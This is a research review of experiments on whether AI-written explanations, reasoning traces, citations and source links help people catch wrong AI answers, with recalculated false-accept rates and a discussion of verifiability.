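In 2023, Si and colleagues compared the source text with explanations written by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model now long out of date. Their participants checked claims written by crowdworkers, a slightly different task from judging a system's answer to a question. Each group of 16 people got a different kind of help, and each person judged 20 hard claims.

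One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, about 1,900 words. A third saw the claims with a short explanation that the model had written after receiving the same ten paragraphs. The explanation included the model's verdict on the claim. Of two further groups, one saw arguments for both sides and the other saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The model's verdicts were right 59.5 percent of the time without the paragraphs and 78 percent of the time with them.

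One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The explanation confirmed both points in a few sentences, naming Voyager 2 and giving the number of moons as 14. The printed extract from the first retrieved paragraph describes Voyager 2's approach and Neptune's magnetic field but doesn't settle either point, so a participant would have had to keep reading to check the claim.

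| | Claim only | Ten paragraphs | Model-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims judged correctly | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when the model's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when the model's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Average time per claim | – | 2.53 minutes | 1.01 minutes |

The explanation saved a minute and a half per claim without lowering overall accuracy. Participants given the paragraphs can't have read them all closely, since 1,900 words in 2.53 minutes is about 740 words a minute. They probably skimmed, helped somewhat by an interface that highlighted keywords.

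When the model's verdict was wrong, participants who read its explanation agreed with it 65 percent of the time. The group with no help also did worse on these claims, so they were harder in general. But people who read the paragraphs still judged 54 percent of them correctly, 19 points more than people who read the explanation. Based on the published spreads, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the difference is probably real. The 14-point gap between the explanation and no help is less certain, though Si and colleagues report it as significant.

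People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that wrong explanations rarely made them stop and check. Yet they reported less confidence than people given the paragraphs, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

The tie in overall accuracy depends on how often the model was right. If its verdicts are right with probability a, explanations beat paragraphs when

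0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

which means when a is above about 0.70. GPT-3.5, at 0.78, was only a little above that point. If the same rates held for a model that was right 95 percent of the time, people would judge 84 percent of claims correctly with explanations and 78 percent with paragraphs. They would also miss more of the model's mistakes, about 33 of the 50 in every 1,000 claims instead of 23. The rates might well change, though, because the few mistakes that a stronger model makes could be harder to catch.

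### Similar accuracy with three times as many false accepts

The 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues is closer to question answering. An AI tool filled in fields such as "Location of the study" from articles about threatened animals, and 162 people judged whether each answer was correct. They had the whole article as a PDF, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a model-written explanation.

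| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

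The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the differences in acceptance were (p < 0.001). Together with the base rate, these two measures are enough to recover the false-accept rate, FA. Let A be the share of all answers that people accepted, C the share that they judged correctly, H the share of right answers that they accepted, and b the base rate. Then

A = bH + (1 − b)FA

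C = bH + (1 − b)(1 − FA)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes H:

A − C = (1 − b)(2FA − 1)

FA = ½ + (A − C) / [2(1 − b)]

The base rate was 0.7, so the last denominator is 0.6:

- Whole article: FA = 0.5 + (0.715 − 0.857) / 0.6 = 0.26
- Three paragraphs: FA = 0.5 + (0.647 − 0.831) / 0.6 = 0.19
- Model-written explanation: FA = 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6 = 0.60

Putting each false-accept rate (FA) back into the first equation gives H, and the false-reject rate is 1 − H. These figures are approximate because the 70 percent base rate is an average, but a base rate of 68 or 72 percent would change the false-accept rates by only about two points. Irons and colleagues also found that people with explanations were significantly less accurate on the wrong answers than either of the other groups.

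Each participant judged 15 answers, of which four or five were wrong. On average, participants shown the three paragraphs accepted about 0.9 wrong answers and rejected 1.7 right ones, while those shown the explanation accepted 2.7 wrong answers and rejected 0.2 right ones. The total number of mistakes was similar, at 2.5 and 2.9, but someone checking a medical or legal dataset with the explanation would leave three times as many wrong answers in it.

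At another base rate, the same behaviour would have produced very different accuracy:

| Share of answers that are right | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (calculated) | 82% | 82% | 69% |
| 70% (reported) | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| 95% (calculated) | 90% | 84% | 95% |

If half of the answers had been wrong, the explanation would have looked clearly harmful. If 5 percent had been wrong, it would have looked best, but only because people who read it accepted almost every answer, and someone who accepted every answer would also have been right 95 percent of the time.

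The calculated sensitivity d′ is similar in all three groups, at 1.97 with the whole article, 1.87 with the paragraphs and 1.83 with the explanation. Acceptance bias c differs much more, at −0.35, −0.07 and −1.15 respectively. These figures suggest that the explanation made people far more willing to accept answers without making them much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

However, d′ may be misleading here because the model's explanations sometimes contradicted the planted answer, and those errors must have been easy to catch. If the explanations contradicted a quarter of the wrong answers and participants caught all of those, then participants accepted about 79 percent of the wrong answers that the explanations supported.

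The explanations increased participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Participants trusted the explanations themselves no more than the article or the paragraphs, and all three groups were equally confident in their judgements, so a survey about the explanations would not have revealed the problem. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), although the researchers point out that accepting more answers may itself have led people to think the AI was accurate.

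### Short facts and longer answers

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as a location or a technology, from synthesised ones, which listed or summarised several points. For simple answers, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. For synthesised answers, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the explanation (p = 0.02). They also did somewhat better than people with the three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

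Most of the excess acceptance also came from synthesised answers. People given explanations accepted far more of these than people given the article, and people given the paragraphs accepted the fewest.

The article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, shows why longer answers are harder to check. The correct entry for "Threats to the animal" listed predators, changes in spring weather and the resulting loss of eggs and chicks. To confirm it, a reader needs text about every item, and three paragraphs may not cover them all. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm. An explanation can address the whole list in one place, so a reader who finds checking hard can simply agree with it.

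### Automating the search and automating the decision

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from research on automation, between software that only finds relevant information and software that also recommends a decision. Automating the search usually helps, but automating the decision is riskier because people pay less attention, know less about the case and become worse at noticing errors. Showing people the three paragraphs automated only the search, while the explanation also gave them a conclusion.

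This fits both the results and the 2023 experiment, in which people who saw Wikipedia paragraphs resisted the model's mistakes better than people who saw its verdict and reasons. But the explanation in the 2026 experiment differed from the paragraphs in other ways that could have raised acceptance.

The explanations came from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, with reasoning effort set to low and a prompt to justify the answer. A stronger model with a neutral prompt, such as "Is this answer correct?", would probably have justified fewer of the planted errors. The 60 percent figure therefore shows what can happen when a model is prompted to justify whatever answer it is given, and is a poor estimate for a product that checks its answers.

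Participants were also misinformed about where the explanations came from. They read in the instructions that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain why it was correct or not. In fact, the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was told to defend its answers. People have good reason to accept an answer if they believe two separate systems agree on it, so some of the false accepts were a sensible response to wrong information.

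Finally, neither the people given the explanation nor those given the three paragraphs could open the article. The paragraphs at least contained some of its original wording, but a user who doubted an explanation could check it only against any quotations it contained.

A group that saw only a verdict would help to separate these effects. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, included one. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors followed it 66 percent of the time if they saw only the suggestion and 75 percent if they also saw written reasoning. For crowdworkers, the figures were 76 and 80 percent. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on overreliance. If the same holds for question answering, much of the overreliance comes from the recommendation itself, and written reasoning increases it somewhat.

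### Reasons without a verdict

Text from a model can mislead people even without a verdict. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, read a model's rationale (its stated reasons) and answer again. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller models, all much weaker than current ones. The researchers took the majority answer of five people for each question and sorted the rationales into three groups.

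| | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | Elementary science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useful: people were wrong before and right after | 18% | 15% |
| Not useful: people were wrong after | 35% | 55% |
| Unsure: people were right both times | 47% | 30% |

The "not useful" group combines people the rationale misled with people who were wrong both before and after reading it, so the table doesn't show whether rationales helped on balance. On the yes-or-no questions, people were right 65 percent of the time after reading the rationale. Before reading it, they could have been right anywhere from 47 percent of the time, if the rationales misled nobody, to 82 percent, if every "not useful" rationale turned a right answer into a wrong one.

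In one example from Joshi and colleagues, people were asked whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. They read a rationale in which Atkins had recorded with 50 Cent and was known as "a good friend", and they wrongly answered yes. Another rationale dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but still led people to the right answer, that Al Capone could have read works from the movement.

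A more accurate model didn't necessarily give more useful rationales. The model that answered the most yes-or-no questions correctly (67 percent) also had the highest share of rationales that left people with the wrong answer (44 percent). GPT-3 answered 60 percent correctly, but only 26 percent of its rationales did this.

### When users see the model's reasoning

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they give an answer. In the 2026 experiment, by contrast, the model started with an answer and had to write an explanation defending it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) points out that traces contain self-checks, inconsistencies and signs of doubt, which might help users judge when an answer is wrong.

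*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations with 125 people, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the model's full reasoning trace. Another saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A third group saw an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, and a fourth saw arguments for and against the answer.

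| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The results for the argument written afterwards fit that conclusion better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4 points. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so that rise could easily be due to chance, and the study could also have missed a real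 increase with traces.

Participants' reactions suggest that confusing traces may have helped by warning them that an answer could be wrong. When people found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, and 56 percent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent of answers, and 67 percent of their judgements were correct. People found the argument written afterwards helpful more often (83 percent of the time, against 57 percent for traces), so it gave them fewer such warnings.

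Summaries may lose some of this benefit. In a larger experiment, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (*Explaining Too Much?*) had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems like those in the US law school admission test. People who saw a summary of the trace beside the answer did no better than those who saw only the answer.

A trace can also contain a mistake even when the answer is right. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people answers to factual questions with either sound or flawed reasoning. In their published example, the model correctly answers that Miami isn't on the West Coast, but the flawed reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. Participants accepted 94 percent of answers with sound reasoning and 86 percent with flawed reasoning. The extra rejections with flawed reasoning are false rejects when the answer is right, as in the Miami example.

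Whether people notice a flaw in an explanation depends partly on its format. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in reasoning from GPT-5's replies and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7 percent of the sound examples. With a format that set out a plan first, which more of them preferred, they located only 57.1 percent and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent.

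These percentages come from very few judgements. The false-alarm rates match 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 26, a difference of only three responses, although the difference in locating errors is much larger. The examples averaged fewer than four steps, and participants knew they were looking for mistakes. People reading a long trace to get an answer would probably find fewer mistakes.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that 125 people detected 73.5 percent of errors with standard step-by-step text and between 80.6 and 85.6 percent with three interactive layouts. They were also slightly faster with the interactive layouts.

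Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones. Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a situation and its reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. About 69 percent noticed a contradiction and 66 percent an invented detail, but only 39 percent noticed that an important step was missing. Even when the reasoning was sound, 16 percent reported an error, so some of the people who reported one when a step was missing were probably guessing. Moral judgements have no agreed right answer, but omissions may be just as hard to spot in factual reasoning. In the 2025 highlighting experiment, for example, the students who accepted "two" as the number of field goals had missed one that the model left out.

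The tone of the reasoning also affects whether people accept an answer. When Park and colleagues made the wording more confident, the odds that people reported an error fell by about 40 percent. Sun and colleagues added a closing sentence about how certain the model was. Participants accepted 96 percent of answers when that sentence expressed confidence, 91 percent when there was no such sentence and 84 percent when it expressed doubt. The researchers attached these sentences equally often to sound and flawed reasoning, so the sentences could not help participants decide which answers to accept.

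## Citations and source documents that users can open

A citation lets users compare the answer with text that someone else wrote, whereas an argument or a reasoning trace gives them only the model's own words. In a 2025 experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with links, even though most participants never clicked one. In a 2026 experiment that put the documents in the same window as the answer, nearly everyone opened them.

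### How rewriting slows down checking

The further an answer's wording moves from its source, the longer people take to check it. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Theodora Worledge, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Carlos Guestrin define five steps from copied text to free writing. The evidence sentence about *Marco Polo* might look like this at each step:

| Step | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
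| Extract | The answer is the source text itself | Netflix announced they had canceled "Marco Polo" after two seasons |
| Quotation | Copied words in quotation marks, joined by as few new words as possible | According to Wikipedia, "Netflix announced they had canceled 'Marco Polo' after two seasons" |
| Paraphrase | New words with the same information | Netflix said it was ending *Marco Polo* after its second season |
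| Entailed text | New words that may leave things out or draw a conclusion, but add nothing | *Marco Polo* has two seasons |
| Free abstraction | New words that may include claims the cited text doesn't support | *Marco Polo* has two seasons and was one of Netflix's most expensive series |

The definitions compare a sentence in the answer, u, with the quotes it cites, Q. Quotation and paraphrase require Q ⇔ u, meaning the two contain the same information. Entailed text requires only Q ⇒ u, so the sentence may contain less information than the quotes but not more. Free abstraction has neither requirement, and the citation marker doesn't show which claims in the sentence the quotes support.

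Rewriting makes answers more useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted version listed the directors and their nationalities without answering the question, while the entailed version began with "No". Another question was who plays Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*. The quotation described the role but referred to the actress only as "she", while the free version named Elaine Stritch.

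Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems on 480 queries, which included ordinary Google searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, questions that needed several facts, and medical questions. Five systems followed the five steps. The sixth was GPT-4 with citations that Google's software found after the answer was complete, and the seventh was Gemini as of August and September 2024. The researchers recruited 31 people to evaluate the answers.

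One of their measures was time to verify, which is how long a person needs to decide whether the cited text supports everything in a sentence. Because some people read faster than others, the researchers compared each person with their own average:

relative time to verify = time for this sentence / the same person's average time for a sentence made of quotations

Paraphrased sentences took over 40 percent longer than quotations. Sentences from GPT-4 with citations added afterwards took up to three times as long.

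With a quotation, the reader only has to check that it isn't taken out of context. One answer, for example, quoted a statement about property rights in India from a web page where it was part of an exam question, for students to judge true or false. With a paraphrase, the reader also has to check that the new wording means the same as the original.

Freer writing took longer to check even when the cited text fully supported the sentence. The number of citations explains part of the difference, since GPT-4 with later citations averaged 3.14 per cited sentence, against 1.19 for quotations. But Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than those of the five systems built for the study.

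Shorter answers didn't save checking time either. Entailed answers averaged 33 words and quoted ones 57, yet people took at least as long to check a whole entailed answer as a whole quoted one. Checking probably takes users longer than these times suggest, because the participants saw the cited text highlighted next to the answer. A user with an ordinary link has to open the page and find the relevant passage first.

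These results show how much effort checking takes, but not whether people catch wrong answers. Worledge and colleagues paid participants to check whether the sources supported each sentence, and didn't ask them whether the answer was right. They acknowledge that people may not examine citations thoroughly when checking takes a long time. People also have less reason to check at all when it takes longer, since a check that takes three times as long needs three times the benefit to be worthwhile.

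### How often cited pages support the text

Checking a citation is useful only if the cited page says something about the claim. Researchers often measure this in two ways:

citation precision = citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence / all citations

citation coverage = sentences whose sources together support every claim / all sentences that need a citation

For example, Gemini wrote that a Lana Del Rey song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack for *The Great Gatsby*. The cited text confirmed that the film used the song, so the citation was precise. But it didn't confirm that the song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack, so the sentence lacked coverage.

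In 2024, coverage was 43.4 percent for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards and 15.0 percent for Gemini, mainly because most of Gemini's sentences had no citation. When Gemini did cite a source, it fully supported the sentence about 55 percent of the time, a figure calculated from the researchers' failure analysis. The five systems built for the study, which started from a fixed set of quotes instead of looking for support afterwards, had a precision of 95 to 100 percent.

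Google's system has changed since then, but its citations are still unreliable on difficult questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the resulting AI Overviews. About 21 percent of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Among the cited statements that the researchers could check, a classifier labeled 47.1 percent as supported by their cited pages.

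The classifier was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 76.1 percent of those that human coders considered supported and 9.1 percent of those they considered unsupported. If s is the true share of supported statements, then

0.471 = 0.761s + 0.091(1 − s)

s = (0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.57

The corrected estimate is therefore 57 percent, with a margin of error from 45 to 69 percent. One unsupported statement in the overview was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after the child had bumped their head. None of the cited pages contained this advice.

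Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, 11 percent, in AI Overviews from the spring of 2026. Agnoli and colleagues point out that Xu's questions were simpler and that a different kind of model checked the claims. They also counted support only from the pages cited for each statement, so a statement counted as unsupported if its only support was on a page cited elsewhere in the overview.

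*DeepTRACE* (2025) scores inaccurate citations separately from missing ones. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, for an accuracy of 4/7, or 57 percent. There are ten pairs of a statement and a listed source that supports it, but the answer cites only four of them, for a thoroughness of 4/10. A user who checks one of the three inaccurate citations might wrongly conclude that nothing supports the statement.

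Longer research reports have similar problems. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and over 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model. A user who only checks that a linked page is relevant would miss most of the unsupported claims.

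When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These percentages may be too low, because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the model may not have meant it to cover them all. Also, a language model judged whether the claims were supported, though people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions.

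Other audits give higher and lower figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's Deep Research had an accuracy of 78 percent and Claude with search had 94 percent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested three models on biomedical research questions, reports that the cited papers fully supported 37 percent of the claims and partly supported another 47 percent, so the support rate is 84 percent if partial support counts and 37 percent if it doesn't.

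A user who knows exactly which answers their cited pages support may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Suppose the user accepts every supported answer and rejects the rest. If the pages support a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, the user's false-accept rate is w, and the user can tell right from wrong only to the extent that r exceeds w. If both were 57 percent, the user would reject 43 percent of both the right and the wrong answers, which is no better than guessing.

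Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how well the sources supported an overview and how it scored against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. This suggests that good citations are a weak sign of a good answer. It doesn't prove that r equals w, because the scores apply to whole overviews and mostly reflect missing information instead of false statements.

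### Links and explanations in a controlled experiment

Kim and colleagues tested links directly in a 2025 experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an AI system. The system gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links. Each person saw one right and one wrong answer in each form.

The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. When the question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, for example, the links led to the CIA's World Factbook and two statistics websites. The researchers found that all the sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate.

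| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity d′ (calculated) | Acceptance bias c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

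Links made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising d′ by 0.49 without explanations and by 0.27 with them, and barely changed bias. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, shifting c by about 0.25 in that direction with or without links, and had little effect on d′. This shift toward acceptance would probably have been larger if three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers hadn't contradicted themselves.

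The evidence that links help is fairly strong, since their effect differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), but the benefit was modest. People judged 53 percent of answers correctly with links alone, only slightly better than a coin toss, compared with 45 percent with no aid.

Chatbots with search usually show an explanation and links together. When people saw both, they accepted 76.9 percent of the wrong answers, almost the same as when they saw only the answer. Links seemed to reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points when there was an explanation and by 10 when there wasn't, but the study doesn't establish that this difference is real.

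Links also made people more confident in their judgements, even when the system was wrong. After a wrong answer, average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.43 with links alone and 4.92 with only the answer. With links alone, about two-thirds of people's judgements of wrong answers were mistaken.

### Who clicked the links

Participants clicked at least one link in only 26 percent of the cases where they could have. They clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation (24 percent) than when there wasn't (28 percent), but that could be due to chance. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, while 45 clicked every time and accounted for more than half of the cases with a click.

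| | Judged correctly when the system was right | Judged correctly when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links available | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links available but not clicked | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one link clicked | 81.7% | 37.0% |

When the system was wrong, having links raised accuracy by 7.9 points. Cases with a click contributed about 4.4 points of this (0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5)), and cases without a click contributed about 3.5 points (0.75 × (24.2 − 19.5)). However, people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious of the answer. If so, the pages helped less than the table suggests.

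It is less clear why links would help people who didn't open them. A few may have judged the answer by the visible web addresses. Some participants reported distrusting unsourced answers, but this can't explain the benefit of links, because it would have reduced false accepts when links were missing.

Even people who clicked a link accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers. One possible reason is that the links led to whole web pages, where the relevant fact could be hard to find. Kim and colleagues also picked three sources at random from the five to ten that Perplexity had supplied for each answer, so they may have left out the page that settled the question. Current products could do worse, since their links often don't support the text at all.

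### Documents in the same window

Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach. They showed 208 people a system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict had two boxes next to it, and one click on either opened a document the system had used. Participants then chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

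The three groups differed only in the explanation they received. One read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the system's uncertainty, and the third got no written reasons. The researchers hoped that explaining the uncertainty would make people more careful.

One claim was that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. The system rated this false, with 31 percent certainty. According to the explanation of the verdict, the claim distorted a quotation, which went on to say that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy "in three years or less".

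The uncertainty explanation was harder to follow. According to it, the system became more certain because a headline in the evidence contradicted the claim, and less certain because the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" in the same headline agreed with the claim. But the headline was a denial that a professor had ever said this. Some participants found such explanations confusing or contradictory.

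| Explanation | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Sensitivity d′ (calculated) | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

Across all groups, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the system's predictions. People who read about the system's uncertainty used the fewest wrong predictions, but each group judged only about 280 wrong predictions. The 7-point gap between the two kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real effect of that size.

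People with a written explanation opened less of the evidence, but they were about as good at deciding which predictions to use as people without one. The explanations quoted or summarised the important parts of the documents, so they may have replaced some of the reading. Irons and colleagues found worse results for model-written explanations, but their participants couldn't open the article to check.

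Warren and colleagues gave every group access to the evidence, so their experiment can't establish their conclusion that this access enabled people to evaluate the system successfully. It shows that people will open documents that are easy to reach, but not how much doing so improves their judgment. Even in the group without explanations, where 83 percent opened everything, people used more than a third of the wrong predictions.

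The documents also omitted the names of their sources so that participants wouldn't rely on familiar outlets. Many participants objected, and some tried to guess a document's reliability from its format and language. They often took statistics as a sign of reliability. One participant sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen didn't show where the numbers came from.

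People who trusted the system more were less likely to say they had used the evidence (a correlation of −0.29). If this pattern holds more widely, source documents give the least help to the people most likely to rely on the system too much. Causation could also run the other way, since people who read the evidence may have found mistakes and lost trust.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints this experiment as a chapter, so the thesis and the conference paper are a single piece of evidence.

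### Why the two experiments differ

| | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Warren and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sources | Links to outside web pages | Text that opens in the same window |
| Sources | Three whole web pages, with visible addresses | Two selected documents, with no source names |
| Task | Answer questions about odd facts | Assess claims as if for publication |
| Choices | Yes or no | Use the AI's prediction or do more research |
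| Time limit | None reported | Five minutes per claim |
| People who opened at least one source | 39% | 99% |
| People who opened sources for every item | 15% (at least one link) | 64% (both documents) |

The most obvious explanation for the difference in the last two rows is ease of access. Opening a box takes a second and keeps the answer in view, while a link takes the user to another page that may be long and badly organised. The explanations in the 2026 experiment also referred to the documents by number, which may have prompted people to look, but this can't be the main reason because the group without written explanations opened the most evidence.

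The quality of the sources may also matter, because people have more reason to open a document if they expect it to settle the question. In the 2026 experiment, participants knew that the system had based its verdict on the two documents, and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. Users given three links under an answer have no such assurance, and those who open several pages without finding the relevant fact may stop trying.

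The task probably accounts for part of the gap. Participants who imagine they are about to publish a fact-check may read more carefully than people answering trivia questions. But high stakes don't guarantee that people will open links. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked links only about 7 percent of the time for health questions.

The time limit and the response options are unlikely to explain why people used the evidence more. The five-minute limit was generous, since people in the 2025 experiment spent only one to one and a half minutes per question. Warren and colleagues had also introduced both features to shift people's attention from the evidence to the AI.

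People used only about 36 percent of the wrong predictions in the 2026 experiment, but accepted between 68 and 83 percent of the wrong answers in the 2025 experiment. The response options probably explain part of this difference. Unsure participants could choose more research in 2026, but in 2025 they had to commit to an answer, on questions that most people get wrong. The difference therefore isn't evidence that opening documents in the same window halves overreliance.

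Whether people open sources also depends on their motivation, not only on how easy the sources are to reach. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They clicked sources 64 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent in the online experiment, although both groups had ordinary links. Being watched may have made them more diligent, and they could also ask the chatbot for sources when they wanted them.

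A more direct test would use the same answers and sources throughout, and randomly assign people to see a bare link, the full page in the same window, just the passage that bears on the claim, or no source at all. Comparing the other groups with the no-source group would show how much each form of access improves people's judgements.

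## When an explanation lets users check an answer and when it only persuades

Evidence, summaries, arguments and links have each helped people in some experiments and misled them in others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains such mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer with less effort than working it out themselves. This accounts for many of the results in question answering, but people also accept wrong answers when the text in front of them is enough to catch the mistake.

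### The verifiability argument

Suppose a person asks an AI whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace the line in a few seconds, accept the answer if the path is clear, and solve the maze only if the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match.

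Their argument has four premises:

1. People can do better than both the AI and their own unaided judgement only if they can tell, case by case, when the AI is right.
2. An explanation makes this possible if it contains enough information to settle the answer and the person knows enough to recognise that.
3. Checking has to take less effort than solving the problem.
4. The person has to be willing to check.

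A short calculation shows how easy checking has to be. Let solving a problem cost s and checking the AI's answer cost v, and let the AI be right with probability a. Someone who always checks, and solves the problem only when the AI turns out to be wrong, spends on average

v + (1 − a)s

Suppose a person checks an AI's answer and solves the question alone if the answer is wrong. This saves effort on average when v < as, where v is the effort of checking, s is the effort of solving, and a is the probability that the AI is right. If the AI is right half of the time, checking must take less than half as much effort as solving. If checks never fail, a person who is right with probability h when working alone will be right with probability a + (1 − a)h. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time still raises a person's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent.

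Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how the AI reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is right. For example, an AI may call a film review positive and highlight the praise in its opening lines, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born, even if the AI never used that sentence.

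Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the role of effort in experiments with mazes and a simulated AI. They varied the effort and benefits involved in doing the task and in relying on the AI, and found that explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions. They conclude that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, so overreliance isn't simply a fixed flaw in human thinking.

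Fok and Weld also sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that the explanations did so in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they found no clear case where explanations produced this improvement. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in three of those tasks, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

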